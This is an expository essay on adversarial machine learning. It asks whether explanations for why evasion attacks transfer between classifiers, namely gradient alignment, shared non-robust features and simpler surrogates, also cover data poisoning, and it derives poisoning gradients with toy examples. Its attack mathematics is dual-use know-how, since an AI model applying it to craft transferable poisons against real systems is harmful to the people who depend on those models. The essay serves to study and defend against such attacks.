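# Do theories of adversarial-example transfer explain why data poisoning transfers?

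## How transfer is explained for attacks on trained models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learned models fail when someone manipulates their data. Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs, such as "8" or "9" to a scanned digit, or "malware" or "legitimate" to a phone application. A learning algorithm produces a classifier by adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the program) to lower a loss, which measures how badly the predictions miss the correct labels on a set of training examples. An attacker can interfere before training starts or after it finishes.

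In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly changes an input that a trained model handles correctly so that the model errs. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the model's parameters stay the same. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds data before training, so the learning algorithm, running normally, arrives at different parameters. An availability poison lowers the model's accuracy on clean data in general, for example making a spam filter useless. A targeted poison changes the model's prediction on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other behaviour mostly unchanged.

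These distinctions are standard. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life cycle at which they occur, the property they violate, and three further dimensions that an OECD summary lists. The 2023 edition has separate sections on availability poisoning and targeted poisoning, but its section on transfer is in the chapter on evasion. Most of the theory of transfer also comes from work on evasion.

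Transfer matters because an attacker usually cannot inspect the model under attack, called the victim. The attacker can instead collect similar data, train a substitute model, called the surrogate, and compute the attack on that. The attack transfers if it also succeeds on the victim, and it often does. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) studied attackers who knew how the victim's inputs were represented but did not have its training data, know its model type or have the ability to query it. Simple surrogates trained on a fifth of the available surrogate data produced evasion attacks that transferred about as well as those from surrogates trained on all of it.

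The literature on evasion commonly gives three explanations for why an attack transfers from a surrogate to a victim model. The two models may respond to small input changes in the same direction. They may rely on the same fragile patterns in the data. Or the surrogate may be simple enough that an attack on it depends little on details specific to that model. All three explanations compare trained models, which is appropriate for evasion because both models exist before the attack and neither changes because of it. In poisoning, the victim is trained after the attacker computes the poison, and the poison helps shape the resulting model. The question is whether the three explanations still apply in that case.

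Poisons may fail to transfer. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), a paper on attacks against recommender systems, calls the assumption that they transfer "precarious" and finds that poisons overfit the surrogate, depending on details of its structure that other victim models lack. An adequate theory would have to explain these failures as well as the successes.

### Aligned input gradients

The alignment explanation has the clearest mathematics, and Demontis and colleagues gave it a compact derivation. The victim's loss on an input $x$ with correct label $y$ is $\ell(y, x, w)$, where $w$ are the victim's parameters. A hat marks the surrogate's quantities, such as its parameters $\hat{w}$ and its loss $\hat{\ell}$. The input gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. It has one number per input feature and points in the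 direction in which the loss rises fastest.

Let $\hat{\delta}$ be the change that the attacker computes on the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the loss that the victim suffers on the changed input, and approximate that loss by a straight line around the original input:

$$T = \ell(y, x + \hat{\delta}, w) \approx \ell(y, x, w) + \hat{\delta}^{\top} \nabla_x \ell(y, x, w).$$

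The last term is the damage. To find it one needs $\hat{\delta}$, and the attacker chooses that by looking only at the surrogate. Suppose the attacker may move the input by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ (in the ordinary Euclidean sense) and wants to raise the surrogate's loss as far as possible. Under the same straight-line approximation the best move goes the full distance along the surrogate's own gradient:

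$$\hat{\delta} = \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x \hat{\ell}}{\|\nabla_x \hat{\ell}\|_2}.$$

Substituting this into the damage term gives the increase in the victim's loss:

$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x \hat{\ell}^{\top} \nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \hat{\ell}\|_2} = \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two input gradients. Since a cosine is at most 1, the increase can never exceed $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2$, which is what an attacker with full access to the victim would achieve.

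Two of the three measures that Demontis and colleagues use come straight out of this formula. Gradient size, $S = \|\nabla_x \ell\|$, belongs to the victim alone and sets how much damage is available to anybody. Gradient alignment,

$$R = \frac{\nabla_x \hat{\ell}^{\top} \nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \hat{\ell}\|_2 \, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2},$$

is the cosine between the surrogate's input gradient and the victim's, and it gives the fraction of the available damage that gets through when the attacker has to work on the surrogate.

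For example, suppose an input has two features, the victim's input gradient there is $(3, 4)$, and the attacker's budget is $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The victim's gradient has length 5, so an attacker with full access can raise its loss by 0.5. If the attacker has only a surrogate with gradient $(1, 0)$, the best change on the surrogate is $(0.1, 0)$, which raises the victim's loss by $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$. This equals the budget times the length of the victim's gradient times the cosine between the two gradients, or $0.1 \times 5 \times 0.6$. A surrogate with gradient $(10, 0)$ would give the same result, because the length of the surrogate's gradient cancels. A surrogate with gradient $(4, 3)$ has a cosine of 0.96 with the victim's gradient, so the attack raises the victim's loss by 0.48. With a surrogate gradient of $(4, -3)$, which is at a right angle to the victim's, the attack doesn't raise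 the victim's loss at all, however much it raises the surrogate's.

Consider a flatter victim, with gradient $(0.5, 0)$. The surrogate's gradient, $(1, 0)$, points in exactly the same direction, but the attack raises the loss by only 0.05. That is a sixth of the increase for the steeper victim, where the cosine was only 0.6. A high $R$ therefore means that the attacker loses little by not knowing the victim, but the attack may still do little harm.

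The cosine is exact only for the Euclidean budget. Attacks on images often allow every pixel to change by up to $\varepsilon$, and the best change then depends only on the signs of the surrogate's gradient. In the example, the surrogate with gradient $(4, 3)$ becomes as good as full access because its signs match the victim's, so either attack raises the loss by $0.1 \times (3 + 4) = 0.7$. The surrogate with gradient $(4, -3)$, which was harmless before, now lowers the victim's loss by 0.1. Demontis and colleagues note that the definition of alignment changes slightly with the constraint, but in practice most people compute the cosine anyway. Treating the loss as a straight line is also an approximation, which is reasonable for small changes or for models whose loss curves gently, and poor otherwise.

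In experiments, alignment predicts the transfer of evasion attacks rather well. Demontis and colleagues trained victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images of handwritten 8s and 9s, using linear models, kernel machines (which draw curved boundaries by comparing each input with stored training points) and small neural networks. Across surrogate-victim pairs, $R$ correlated with the similarity between the perturbations computed on the surrogate and on the victim. It also correlated with the ratio of the victim's error under the transferred attack to its error under a full-access attack, the quantity that the derivation links to $R$. Both correlations were statistically significant, and the pattern also held for Android malware.

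Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, ran a later test on deep image networks. They trained surrogates in many ways and correlated each surrogate's properties with the success rate of its attacks. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the correlation between gradient alignment and success ranged from 0.585 to 0.924, depending on the victim and the attacker's budget. On ImageNette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs, it ranged from 0.721 to 0.864. The surrogate's accuracy was a poorer predictor, with correlations that never exceeded 0.29 and were often negative.

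The cosines themselves are surprisingly low, though. Between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, two common image networks of different design, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.141 on CIFAR-10. Attacks from the ordinary surrogate nevertheless fooled VGG-16 in 42.3% of cases at the smallest budget they tried and 90.6% at the largest. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.141 is far above chance. If the victim's gradient is large enough, 14% of the maximum damage can be enough to push an input across a decision boundary. But the low cosine also suggests that the formula explains only part of the transfer. These attacks take many steps, and the formula describes a single step from the starting point. Consistent with this, the correlation between alignment and success on CIFAR-10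 fell as the budget grew, from 0.912 to 0.759 for a ResNet-50 victim.

Alignment also explains some failures of transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the input regions to which different classifiers are sensitive. Similarity was near zero for every pair that included an ordinarily trained model, and transfer within those pairs was weak. Among models hardened against adversarial examples, similarity was consistently positive and transfer was stronger. The paper uses its own measures of similarity and transfer, so its near-zero values do not contradict the 0.141 above. Both studies find that transfer rises and falls with how similarly the models respond.

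### Shared fragile features

There is no obvious reason why two networks with different designs, initial random weights and training samples should have similar input gradients, so alignment itself needs an explanation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the similarity comes from the data.

Their definitions are for a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, rescaled so that over the data it has mean zero and variance one. It might measure how furry an image looks, or something no person would notice. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some positive $\rho$, if it correlates with the label on natural data:

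$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker who may apply, to each input, the worst change from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the $\rho$ condition with $\rho$ bounded away from zero and fails the $\gamma$ condition for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It predicts the label on natural data, but a small adversarial change can reverse that prediction.

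Suppose an input has two coordinates, $a = y$ and $b = 0.05y$, and an attacker can shift each by 0.1. Once $b$ is multiplied by 20 to give it variance one, both features equal the label exactly, so both are as useful as a feature can be. Measured in the direction of the label, the attack reduces $a$ from 1 to 0.9, which leaves it informative, but moves $b$ from 0.05 to $-0.05$, which flips the rescaled feature from $y$ to $-y$. Ordinary training doesn't favor $a$ over $b$, because it uses whatever correlates with the label. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because much of what correlates with the label in real image data is like $b$.

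Non-robust features are properties of the data distribution, so two models trained on independent samples from the same distribution are both likely to learn the same ones. If they do, a perturbation that flips those features for the surrogate also flips them for the victim.

This explanation is compatible with the alignment explanation. In the toy example, a linear model that weights both features equally has an input gradient proportional to $(1, 20)$, because the fragile feature converts small input changes into large feature changes. Doubling the weight on the robust feature makes the gradient proportional to $(2, 20)$, which has a cosine above 0.99 with the first. A model that doesn't use the fragile feature has the gradient $(1, 0)$, whose cosine with the first is about 0.05. So shared reliance on fragile features can strongly align input gradients, but gradients could also align for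 other reasons, such as two networks sharing part of their architecture. This distinction matters more for poisoning than for evasion, because in poisoning one explanation can apply without the other.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues had to find out whether an architecture picks up the same fragile features as a given model. For each training image, they chose a wrong label by a fixed rule (each class moves to the next one), perturbed the image slightly until a standard ResNet-50 assigned it that label, and relabelled it accordingly. To a person, the resulting dataset looks entirely mislabelled. Only the fragile features added by the perturbation relate to the new labels as they would in natural data.

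New networks trained on this relabelled set reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with ordinary labels, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet. When the wrong labels were random instead of following a rule, the figures rose to 63.3% and 87.9%. The rule-based case is harder because everything robust in the image consistently points to the wrong class, yet the networks still learned enough from the fragile patterns to classify natural images. A control experiment used a model trained to resist adversarial examples to build the same rule-based dataset. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell to 5.8%, and the networks mostly learned the shifted labels instead.

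To study transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the rule-based dataset and recorded how well each did on the ordinary test set. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled standard classifiers of the same five architectures, trained on normal data. The architectures that learned better from the relabelled images were also more susceptible to transferred attacks. They found the same relationship with attacks that have to produce one specific wrong label.

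The shared-feature explanation predicts this result, and the test is clever because how well an architecture learns from the relabelled data and how often the attacks fool it are quite different measurements. But the comparison has only five points. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 internally might score high on both measurements as much because of its architecture as because of the data, and the comparison can't separate the two. The evidence that useful non-robust features exist is much stronger than the evidence that they account for most transfer.

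Not all adversarial examples exploit predictive features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In a published response to their work, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations designed not to transfer. These still fooled the model they were built on, but networks trained on them did not learn to classify natural images. The result limits Ilyas and colleagues' account as a theory of adversarial examples in general, since some examples exploit only the quirks of a single model. But it makes the account more plausible as an explanation of *transfer*, because the examples that failed to transfer were also the ones that networks could not use to learn the classification task.

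Later work makes "the same features" more precise. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) considers networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. If two models' feature representations differ only by a rotation or reflection, their optimal attack directions in the input space are identical. In the paper's experiments, transfer was higher when the two models arranged their features more similarly. It was 98% when the data's features were correlated globally, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 5% when they were uncorrelated. On this account, both models must use a feature and also arrange it similarly among their other features, and the correlations in the data determine whether they do.

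*Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes the wide transfer of attacks from adversarially trained surrogates to features that are meaningful to people and common to many models, so the shared features need not be fragile. Attacks can also differ in which similarities between models they depend on. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares two attack methods and finds that one transfers mainly between detectors with the same backbone network, while the other depends more on common pretraining and training data. The paper suggests that a common backbone gives detectors similar input sensitivities, while common data gives them overlapping non-robust cues. This interpretation is plausible, but the paper did not measure gradients or representations. If it is right, alignment through architecture and alignment through data are separate routes to transfer,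 even for evasion attacks.

### Simpler surrogates

The complexity explanation concerns how well the surrogate stands in for the target. Complexity here means a learner's capacity to fit its training data, which depends on its size and its regularization (a penalty or restriction that keeps it from fitting every detail). A complex model's loss has many bumps and dips that come from accidents of its particular training set. An attack that seeks higher loss can end on a bump that no other model has.

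Demontis and colleagues capture this with their third measure, the variability of the loss:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,[\,\ell(y, x, \hat{w})^2\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,[\,\ell(y, x, \hat{w})\,]^2.$$

$V$ is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given attack point across copies of the surrogate retrained on different training sets $\mathcal{D}$ from the same distribution. If two copies have losses of 0.9 and 1.1 at the point, $V$ is 0.01, and an attacker who works on either copy learns something about models of that kind. If the losses are 0.2 and 1.8, the average is still 1 but $V$ is 0.64, and success on one copy is little evidence of success on the other. In the paper's illustration, an attack point found on a high-complexity surrogate fails even against the same type of classifier trained on a different sample, while one found on a low-complexity surrogate works against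 both simple and complex victims.

$V$ has weaker theoretical support than $S$ and $R$. It does not appear in the linear formula, because a linear surface has no bumps and the best attack on it is a single step. The argument for $V$ is based on how real attacks behave on uneven surfaces. If resampling the data moves the peaks, attacks that end on those peaks probably will not transfer.

This argument also connects to alignment. Suppose a surrogate's input gradient is the sum of a stable part, which equals the victim's gradient, and an accidental part at a right angle to it. Its cosine with the victim's gradient is 0.71 if the two parts are equally long, and 0.32 if the accidental part is three times as long. Less variable surrogates would then transfer better *because* they align better. Demontis and colleagues report a similar pattern for evasion, where strongly regularized surrogates had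 more stable gradients and, on average, both better alignment and better transfer.

Complexity therefore affects transfer in two ways. A complex victim tends to have larger input gradients, and so a larger $S$, which means any attack can do it more harm. Attacks crafted on a complex surrogate tend to be less useful because the surrogate has a larger $V$. On this theory, the best case for the attacker is a simple surrogate and a complex victim. $S$ and $V$ allow comparisons only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In the digit experiments, for example, the weakly regularized logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable. $R$ compares a pair of models directly and does not have this restriction.

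For evasion attacks, the evidence for the complexity explanation is weaker than the evidence for alignment. Zhang and colleagues use a notion related to complexity, smoothness, which measures how sharply the surrogate's loss curves around natural inputs. They adapt a lower bound on the probability of transfer that rises with both gradient similarity and the surrogate's smoothness, so in theory both should help. Smoothness correlated with attack success, but less than alignment did in most settings (0.418 to 0.774 on CIFAR-10, 0.410 to 0.625 on ImageNette). The correlation was stronger when the attacker's budget was larger, as one would expect if smoothness determines how far from the starting point the gradient stays informative. Together the two factors explained 69% to 92% of the variance in success rates.

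Smoothness alone is not a reliable way to rank surrogates. Zhang and colleagues compared a method that penalizes large input gradients with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. The gradient penalty produced smoother surrogates, but on CIFAR-10 they did worse than the sharpness-aware ones in 23 of 24 comparisons. On ImageNette they did better in 21 of 24. They conclude that this weakens the claim of Demontis and colleagues, and that a surrogate has to do well on both smoothness and alignment. That seems right, and it means the complexity explanation describes only a tendency for simpler surrogates to help, to the extent that simplifying them does not reduce alignment.

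### What each explanation would predict for poisoning

Demontis and colleagues claim that their measures apply to poisoning after replacing the loss on the attacked input with the validation loss, which is the poisoned victim's loss on clean data that the attacker holds back. (For a targeted poison, it would be the loss on the chosen inputs.) The relevant derivative is then the poisoning gradient, which includes the effect of a training point on the trained parameters.

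This gives the alignment explanation two versions. The literal version predicts that poisons transfer between models with aligned *input* gradients, as evasion attacks do, and the translated version predicts that they transfer between models with aligned *poisoning* gradients. If the evidence favours only the translated version, the algebra still holds, but the intuitive picture of two trained models responding alike does not. Both versions predict that poisons do more damage to victims with larger gradients. They also predict that no surrogate will yield a more damaging poison than the attacker would have crafted using the victim itself, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. If a surrogate did, either the linear approximation or the attacker's search would have failed.

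The shared-feature explanation makes more specific predictions. Suppose an attacker perturbs training images of class A until a surrogate model classifies them as class B, but keeps the correct label A. A model trained on these images should learn to associate the non-robust features of B with the label A, and so misclassify clean images of B as A. Architectures that learn non-robust features most readily should be harmed most, and models whose training discourages such features should be more resistant. A pattern that predicts nothing in natural data is not a non-robust feature, so the explanation gives no reason to expect a poison made of such patterns to transfer. If such a poison does transfer widely, then poison transfer does not require models to rely on the same non-robust features of natural data.

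If the complexity explanation also applies to poisoning, poisons from simple, smooth surrogates should work better than poisons from complex ones against most victims, including complex victims. If the best surrogate is instead the one whose complexity matches the victim's, that would be evidence against this explanation and for alignment. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, a paper on recommender systems, gives the complexity explanation some initial support. It optimizes the poison against the worst-case model instead of one fixed surrogate, and reports better transfer across many victims. That fits the idea that poisons fail when they depend too closely on a single model, although the method reduces this dependence without making the surrogate simpler.

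None of the three explanations has a term for how a model was trained. The starting weights, the learning objective and the training trajectory (the sequence of parameter values from the starting weights to the end of training) can matter only through their effect on the model's gradients, features or smoothness. This omission doesn't matter for evasion, which targets a finished model, but a poison acts throughout training. The explanations are missing something that poisoning depends on if changing only the victim's starting weights, or only the stage of training at which the poison is introduced, changes whether the poison works while the finished models still have similar gradients, features and smoothness.

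## What the mathematics becomes when the attack enters training

In poisoning, every candidate poison yields a different trained model, so the attacker's search has a training run inside it. Demontis and colleagues write this as two optimization problems, one nested in the other. Let $x_p$ be the poison, $L_{\text{tr}}$ the loss on the training set including the poison, and $L_{\text{val}}$ the validation loss, which the attacker wants to raise:

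$$\max_{x_p} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{tr}}(w, x_p).$$

The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters $w^*$ that best fit the poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker places the poison so that those parameters do badly on clean data. The poison never appears among the validation examples, so it can affect the validation loss only by changing $w^*$.

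### The poisoning gradient

To improve a poison by small steps, the attacker needs to know how the validation loss changes as the poison moves. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_p} L_{\text{val}}(w^*) = \nabla_x L_{\text{val}} + \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\top} \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}.$$

The first term on the right is the direct effect of the poison on the attacker's objective with the parameters held fixed. It is zero here because the validation loss does not depend directly on the poison. (In evasion, it is the only term.) The derivative $\partial w^*/\partial x_p$, which is the change in the trained parameters as the poison changes, is hard to compute because there is usually no formula for $w^*$ to differentiate.

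Implicit differentiation gets around this. At a minimum of the training loss, its gradient with respect to the parameters is zero. If the poison moves a little and the learner retrains, the parameters settle at a new minimum, where the gradient is zero again. So the change in the gradient due to the poison's move and the change due to the parameters' response must cancel:

$$\nabla_x \nabla_w L_{\text{tr}} + \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\top} \nabla_w^2 L_{\text{tr}} = 0.$$

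Solving for the unknown derivative and substituting it into the chain rule gives the poisoning gradient:

$$\nabla_{x_p} L_{\text{val}}(w^*) = \nabla_x L_{\text{val}} - (\nabla_x \nabla_w L_{\text{tr}})\,(\nabla_w^2 L_{\text{tr}})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L_{\text{val}}.$$

The product is easiest to read from the right. The factor $\nabla_w L_{\text{val}}$ describes which parameter changes would hurt the model on clean data. The Hessian $\nabla_w^2 L_{\text{tr}}$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse converts a push on the parameters into the distance they travel before the rest of the training data stops them. A push of size 1 moves the parameters by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10 and by 10 in a direction with curvature 0.1. The mixed derivative $\nabla_x \nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}$ describes how moving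 the poison changes its push on the parameters. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters against the gradient.

The mixed derivative is also the rate at which the poison's input gradient changes with the parameters, since the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The input gradient enters the formula only through this rate of change, so two models can have the same input gradient and still differ in every factor of this product.

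Demontis and colleagues then repeat their argument for evasion with the poisoning gradient in place of the input gradient. If $g$ is the victim's poisoning gradient, $\hat{g}$ the surrogate's, and the attacker may move the poison by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the best move on the surrogate raises the victim's validation loss by approximately

$$\varepsilon \, \frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} = \varepsilon \, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta.$$

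This has the same form as before, with $\theta$ now the angle between the two poisoning gradients. The gradients can be compared even when the models have different designs, because a poisoning gradient has one number per input feature, however many parameters the model has.

The same algebra therefore applies to poisoning, but the cosine now compares how two learners respond to retraining. Those responses depend on all of the training data through the Hessian, whereas the input gradient depends on the data only through the finished model.

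### The same model with the opposite response

A small example shows that one kind of alignment can be perfect while the other is absent. Two learners fit a linear model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ by least squares, minimizing half the sum of squared errors. The labels are generated by $w = (1, 1)$ without noise. The surrogate trains on the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(2, -1)$, whose labels are both 1. The victim trains on $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, with labels 1 and 3. Both learners recover $w = (1, 1)$ exactly, so they compute the same function. Their input gradients therefore agree at every point, and any evasion attack on one works equally well on the other.

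For least squares the Hessian is $X^{\top}X$, where $X$ is the matrix with the training inputs as its rows. The surrogate's Hessian and its inverse are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the victim's are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the attacker adds a poison at the origin with label 1. The model has no constant term, so it predicts 0 at the origin whatever its weights are, and the poison has no effect until it moves. The attacker wants to raise the prediction at $(1, 0)$, which is $w_1$, so the gradient of the objective with respect to the weights is $(1, 0)$. The gradient of the poison's loss with respect to the weights is $(w^{\top}x - 1)\,x$, and the derivative of this gradient with respect to $x$ at the origin is minus the identity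 matrix. The two minus signs cancel, so the poisoning gradient is the first column of the inverse Hessian: $(1, 2)$ for the surrogate and $(1, -2)$ for the victim. Their cosine is $(1 - 4)/5 = -0.6$.

The attacker follows the surrogate's gradient and moves the poison to $h(1, 2)$ for some small $h$. To first order, the surrogate's weights change by $h(5, 12)$ and the victim's by $h(-3, 8)$. The surrogate's prediction at $(1, 0)$ therefore rises by $5h$, as the attacker wanted, while the victim's falls by $3h$. The cosine formula also gives $-3h$ for the victim, as the product of the distance moved, $\sqrt{5}h$, the length of the victim's gradient, $\sqrt{5}$, and the cosine, $-0.6$.

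Both learners raise their prediction at the poison point, but their other data constrain the weight changes differently. The surrogate can raise both weights because doing so changes its prediction at $(2, -1)$ by only $10h - 12h = -2h$. The same change would raise the victim's prediction at $(2, 1)$ by $22h$, so the victim instead raises the second weight and lowers the first, which changes its prediction there by only $2h$.

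This refutes the literal version of the alignment explanation as a general rule, since the input gradients are perfectly aligned and the poison still backfires. The translated version predicts the result exactly. The example is extreme, though, because the two features are negatively correlated in the surrogate's data and positively correlated in the victim's. An attacker who samples from the victim's population would normally see similar correlations. If the victim's off-diagonal entries were $-1$ instead of 2, the cosine would be 0.95. For linear models, then, a shared data distribution can align poisoning gradients by making the Hessians similar, which is a different mechanism from learning the same function.

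Regularization can make two learners' poisoning gradients more aligned while making their input gradients less aligned. Suppose both learners add a penalty of $\tfrac{9}{2}\|w\|^2$ to their training loss, which adds 9 to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. The cosine of the poisoning gradients rises from $-0.6$ to 0.92, but the learners no longer agree on the function. The surrogate's weights become about $(0.21, -0.06)$ and the victim's about $(0.47, 0.21)$, with a cosine of 0.77. In a linear model, the weights determine the direction of the input gradients up to sign. The penalty also shortens each poisoning gradient from 2.24 to 0.075, so the better-aligned poison can do only about a thirtieth of the harm per unit of movement.

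The poisoning gradient that Demontis and colleagues derive for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, has the same structure. Its Hessian in the weights is

$$C \sum_i z_i \, x_i x_i^{\top} + I,$$

where $C$ is the weight on the data relative to the regularization and $z_i$ is close to zero for training points that the classifier labels with confidence. With a small $C$ the identity matrix dominates, and every such learner has nearly the same inverse Hessian regardless of its data. With a large $C$ the inverse depends heavily on which points each learner is still unsure about. A surrogate regularized like the victim should therefore be better aligned with it than one regularized very differently, at least as far as this factor is concerned. The complexity explanation gives no reason for such matching.

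### What the derivation assumes

The poisoning gradient describes the effect of retraining only if the poison moves by small amounts, the training loss has a single minimum with an invertible Hessian, training reaches that minimum, and multiple poisons do not interact.

Even for least squares, it is only an approximation to treat moves as small and poisons as non-interacting. Under that approximation, a move of $h = 0.1$ in the example raises the surrogate's prediction by 0.5, but the exact increase is 0.27. At $h = 1/3$ the poison sits at $(1/3, 2/3)$, where the clean model already predicts 1, and it has no effect. Two identical poisons at $h = 0.1$ raise the prediction by 0.44, less than twice 0.27, because the first makes the training loss more curved in the direction the second pushes. Demontis and colleagues add up to 125 poisons to 500 clean examples and optimize them one at a time,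 so each gradient is correct only for the current positions of the others. With so many poisons, a cosine measured at the start may be a poor guide to where the search ends up.

Deep networks violate the remaining assumptions. They often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well. Suppose the linear model had only the training point $(1, 0)$ with label 1. Every weight vector $(1, c)$ fits it, so the Hessian is zero in the direction of the second weight and has no inverse. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step down the loss, never changes $c$. If it starts from $(0, 0)$ it ends at $(1, 0)$, and from $(0, 5)$ it ends at $(1, 5)$. The two results agree on the training point but predict 0 and 5 at the input $(0, 1)$. The derivative of the trained parameters is therefore undefined without the starting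 weights, which the two-level formulation omits. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the inner problem may have several solutions, and they leave the design of efficient availability poisons against neural networks as an open problem.

Statisticians have long used the inverse-Hessian formula, under the name influence functions, to estimate how a model would change if one training example were removed. The poisoning gradient measures how an example's influence changes as the example moves, so tests of influence functions indirectly test the poisoning gradient too. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that these estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters like the one in the example above, was important for good estimates in some architectures and datasets.

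Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided this error into five parts and measured each on tasks from regression to language modelling. Three parts accounted for most of it. First, the formula describes a model that continues from its trained weights, while the comparison model retrains from scratch and may arrive at a different minimum. Second, practitioners add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, which in effect keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. Third, networks usually stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also adds the effect of extra training. The other two parts, which come from treating the response as linear and inverting the Hessian approximately, were at least ten times smaller in most networks.

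For poisoning, the gap between continuing training and retraining probably matters most. A victim trained from random weights on data that already contains the poison is like the retrained model, which the formula predicts badly. A victim that is already trained, and is then briefly trained further on poisoned data, is closer to the case the formula describes. The small straight-line error may not stay small under poisoning, because Bae and colleagues removed ordinary training examples, whereas an attacker chooses unusual ones and often many of them.

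*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that influence functions may perform poorly on models that have not converged, and that differentiating through the training run avoids this problem.

### Following the training run step by step

Gradient descent gives an explicit rule for the parameters at each step, so it is possible to differentiate the rule itself without assuming a minimum. With step size $\eta$, the update is

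$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}(w_t, x_p).$$

Let $J_t = \partial w_t / \partial x_p$ be the sensitivity of the parameters at step $t$ to the poison's position, $H_t$ the Hessian at that step, and $M_t$ the derivative of the training gradient with respect to the poison (the mixed derivative again, transposed). The poison influences the next parameters in two ways, through the current parameters and through its own push at this step:

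$$J_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,J_t - \eta M_t.$$

The starting weights do not depend on the poison, so $J_0 = 0$. Applying the rule $T$ times gives

$$J_T = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (I - \eta H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{t+1}) \, M_t,$$

and the poisoning gradient is $J_T^{\top} \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(w_T)$. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derive the same recursion for changing a training example's weight in the loss instead of its position, with the same factor carrying earlier effects forward.

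Each term in the sum is the push at one step, multiplied by a factor for every later step. With a step size of 0.1, a direction with curvature 1 has the factor 0.9, so 0.12 of the push remains after 20 later steps. If the loss bends downward in that direction, with curvature $-0.5$, the factor is 1.05 and the push grows to 2.65 times its original size over the same 20 steps. Later training can therefore shrink or amplify a poison's early effect, depending on the curvature of the loss along the rest of the path.

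The inverse Hessian gives the wrong direction when curvature is negative. For a curvature of $-0.5$ its value is $-2$, which would imply that a push to the right moves the parameter to the left. In fact, a parameter at the top of a hill moves the way it is pushed and keeps going. The step-by-step formula gives the correct direction because it follows the parameter's motion instead of calculating where it would come to rest.

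When the Hessian and the mixed derivative stay constant, the two approaches agree in the long run. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ then contributes

$$\eta \sum_{j=0}^{T-1} (1 - \eta\lambda)^j = \frac{1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^T}{\lambda},$$

which tends to $1/\lambda$, the corresponding value of the inverse Hessian, provided that $\lambda$ is positive and the steps are not too large. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show under broader conditions that influence functions approximate the step-by-step derivative after long enough training, without requiring a convex loss (one with a single bowl shape). That helps explain why the inverse-Hessian formula is useful for networks at all, although it gives no guarantee for a short run.

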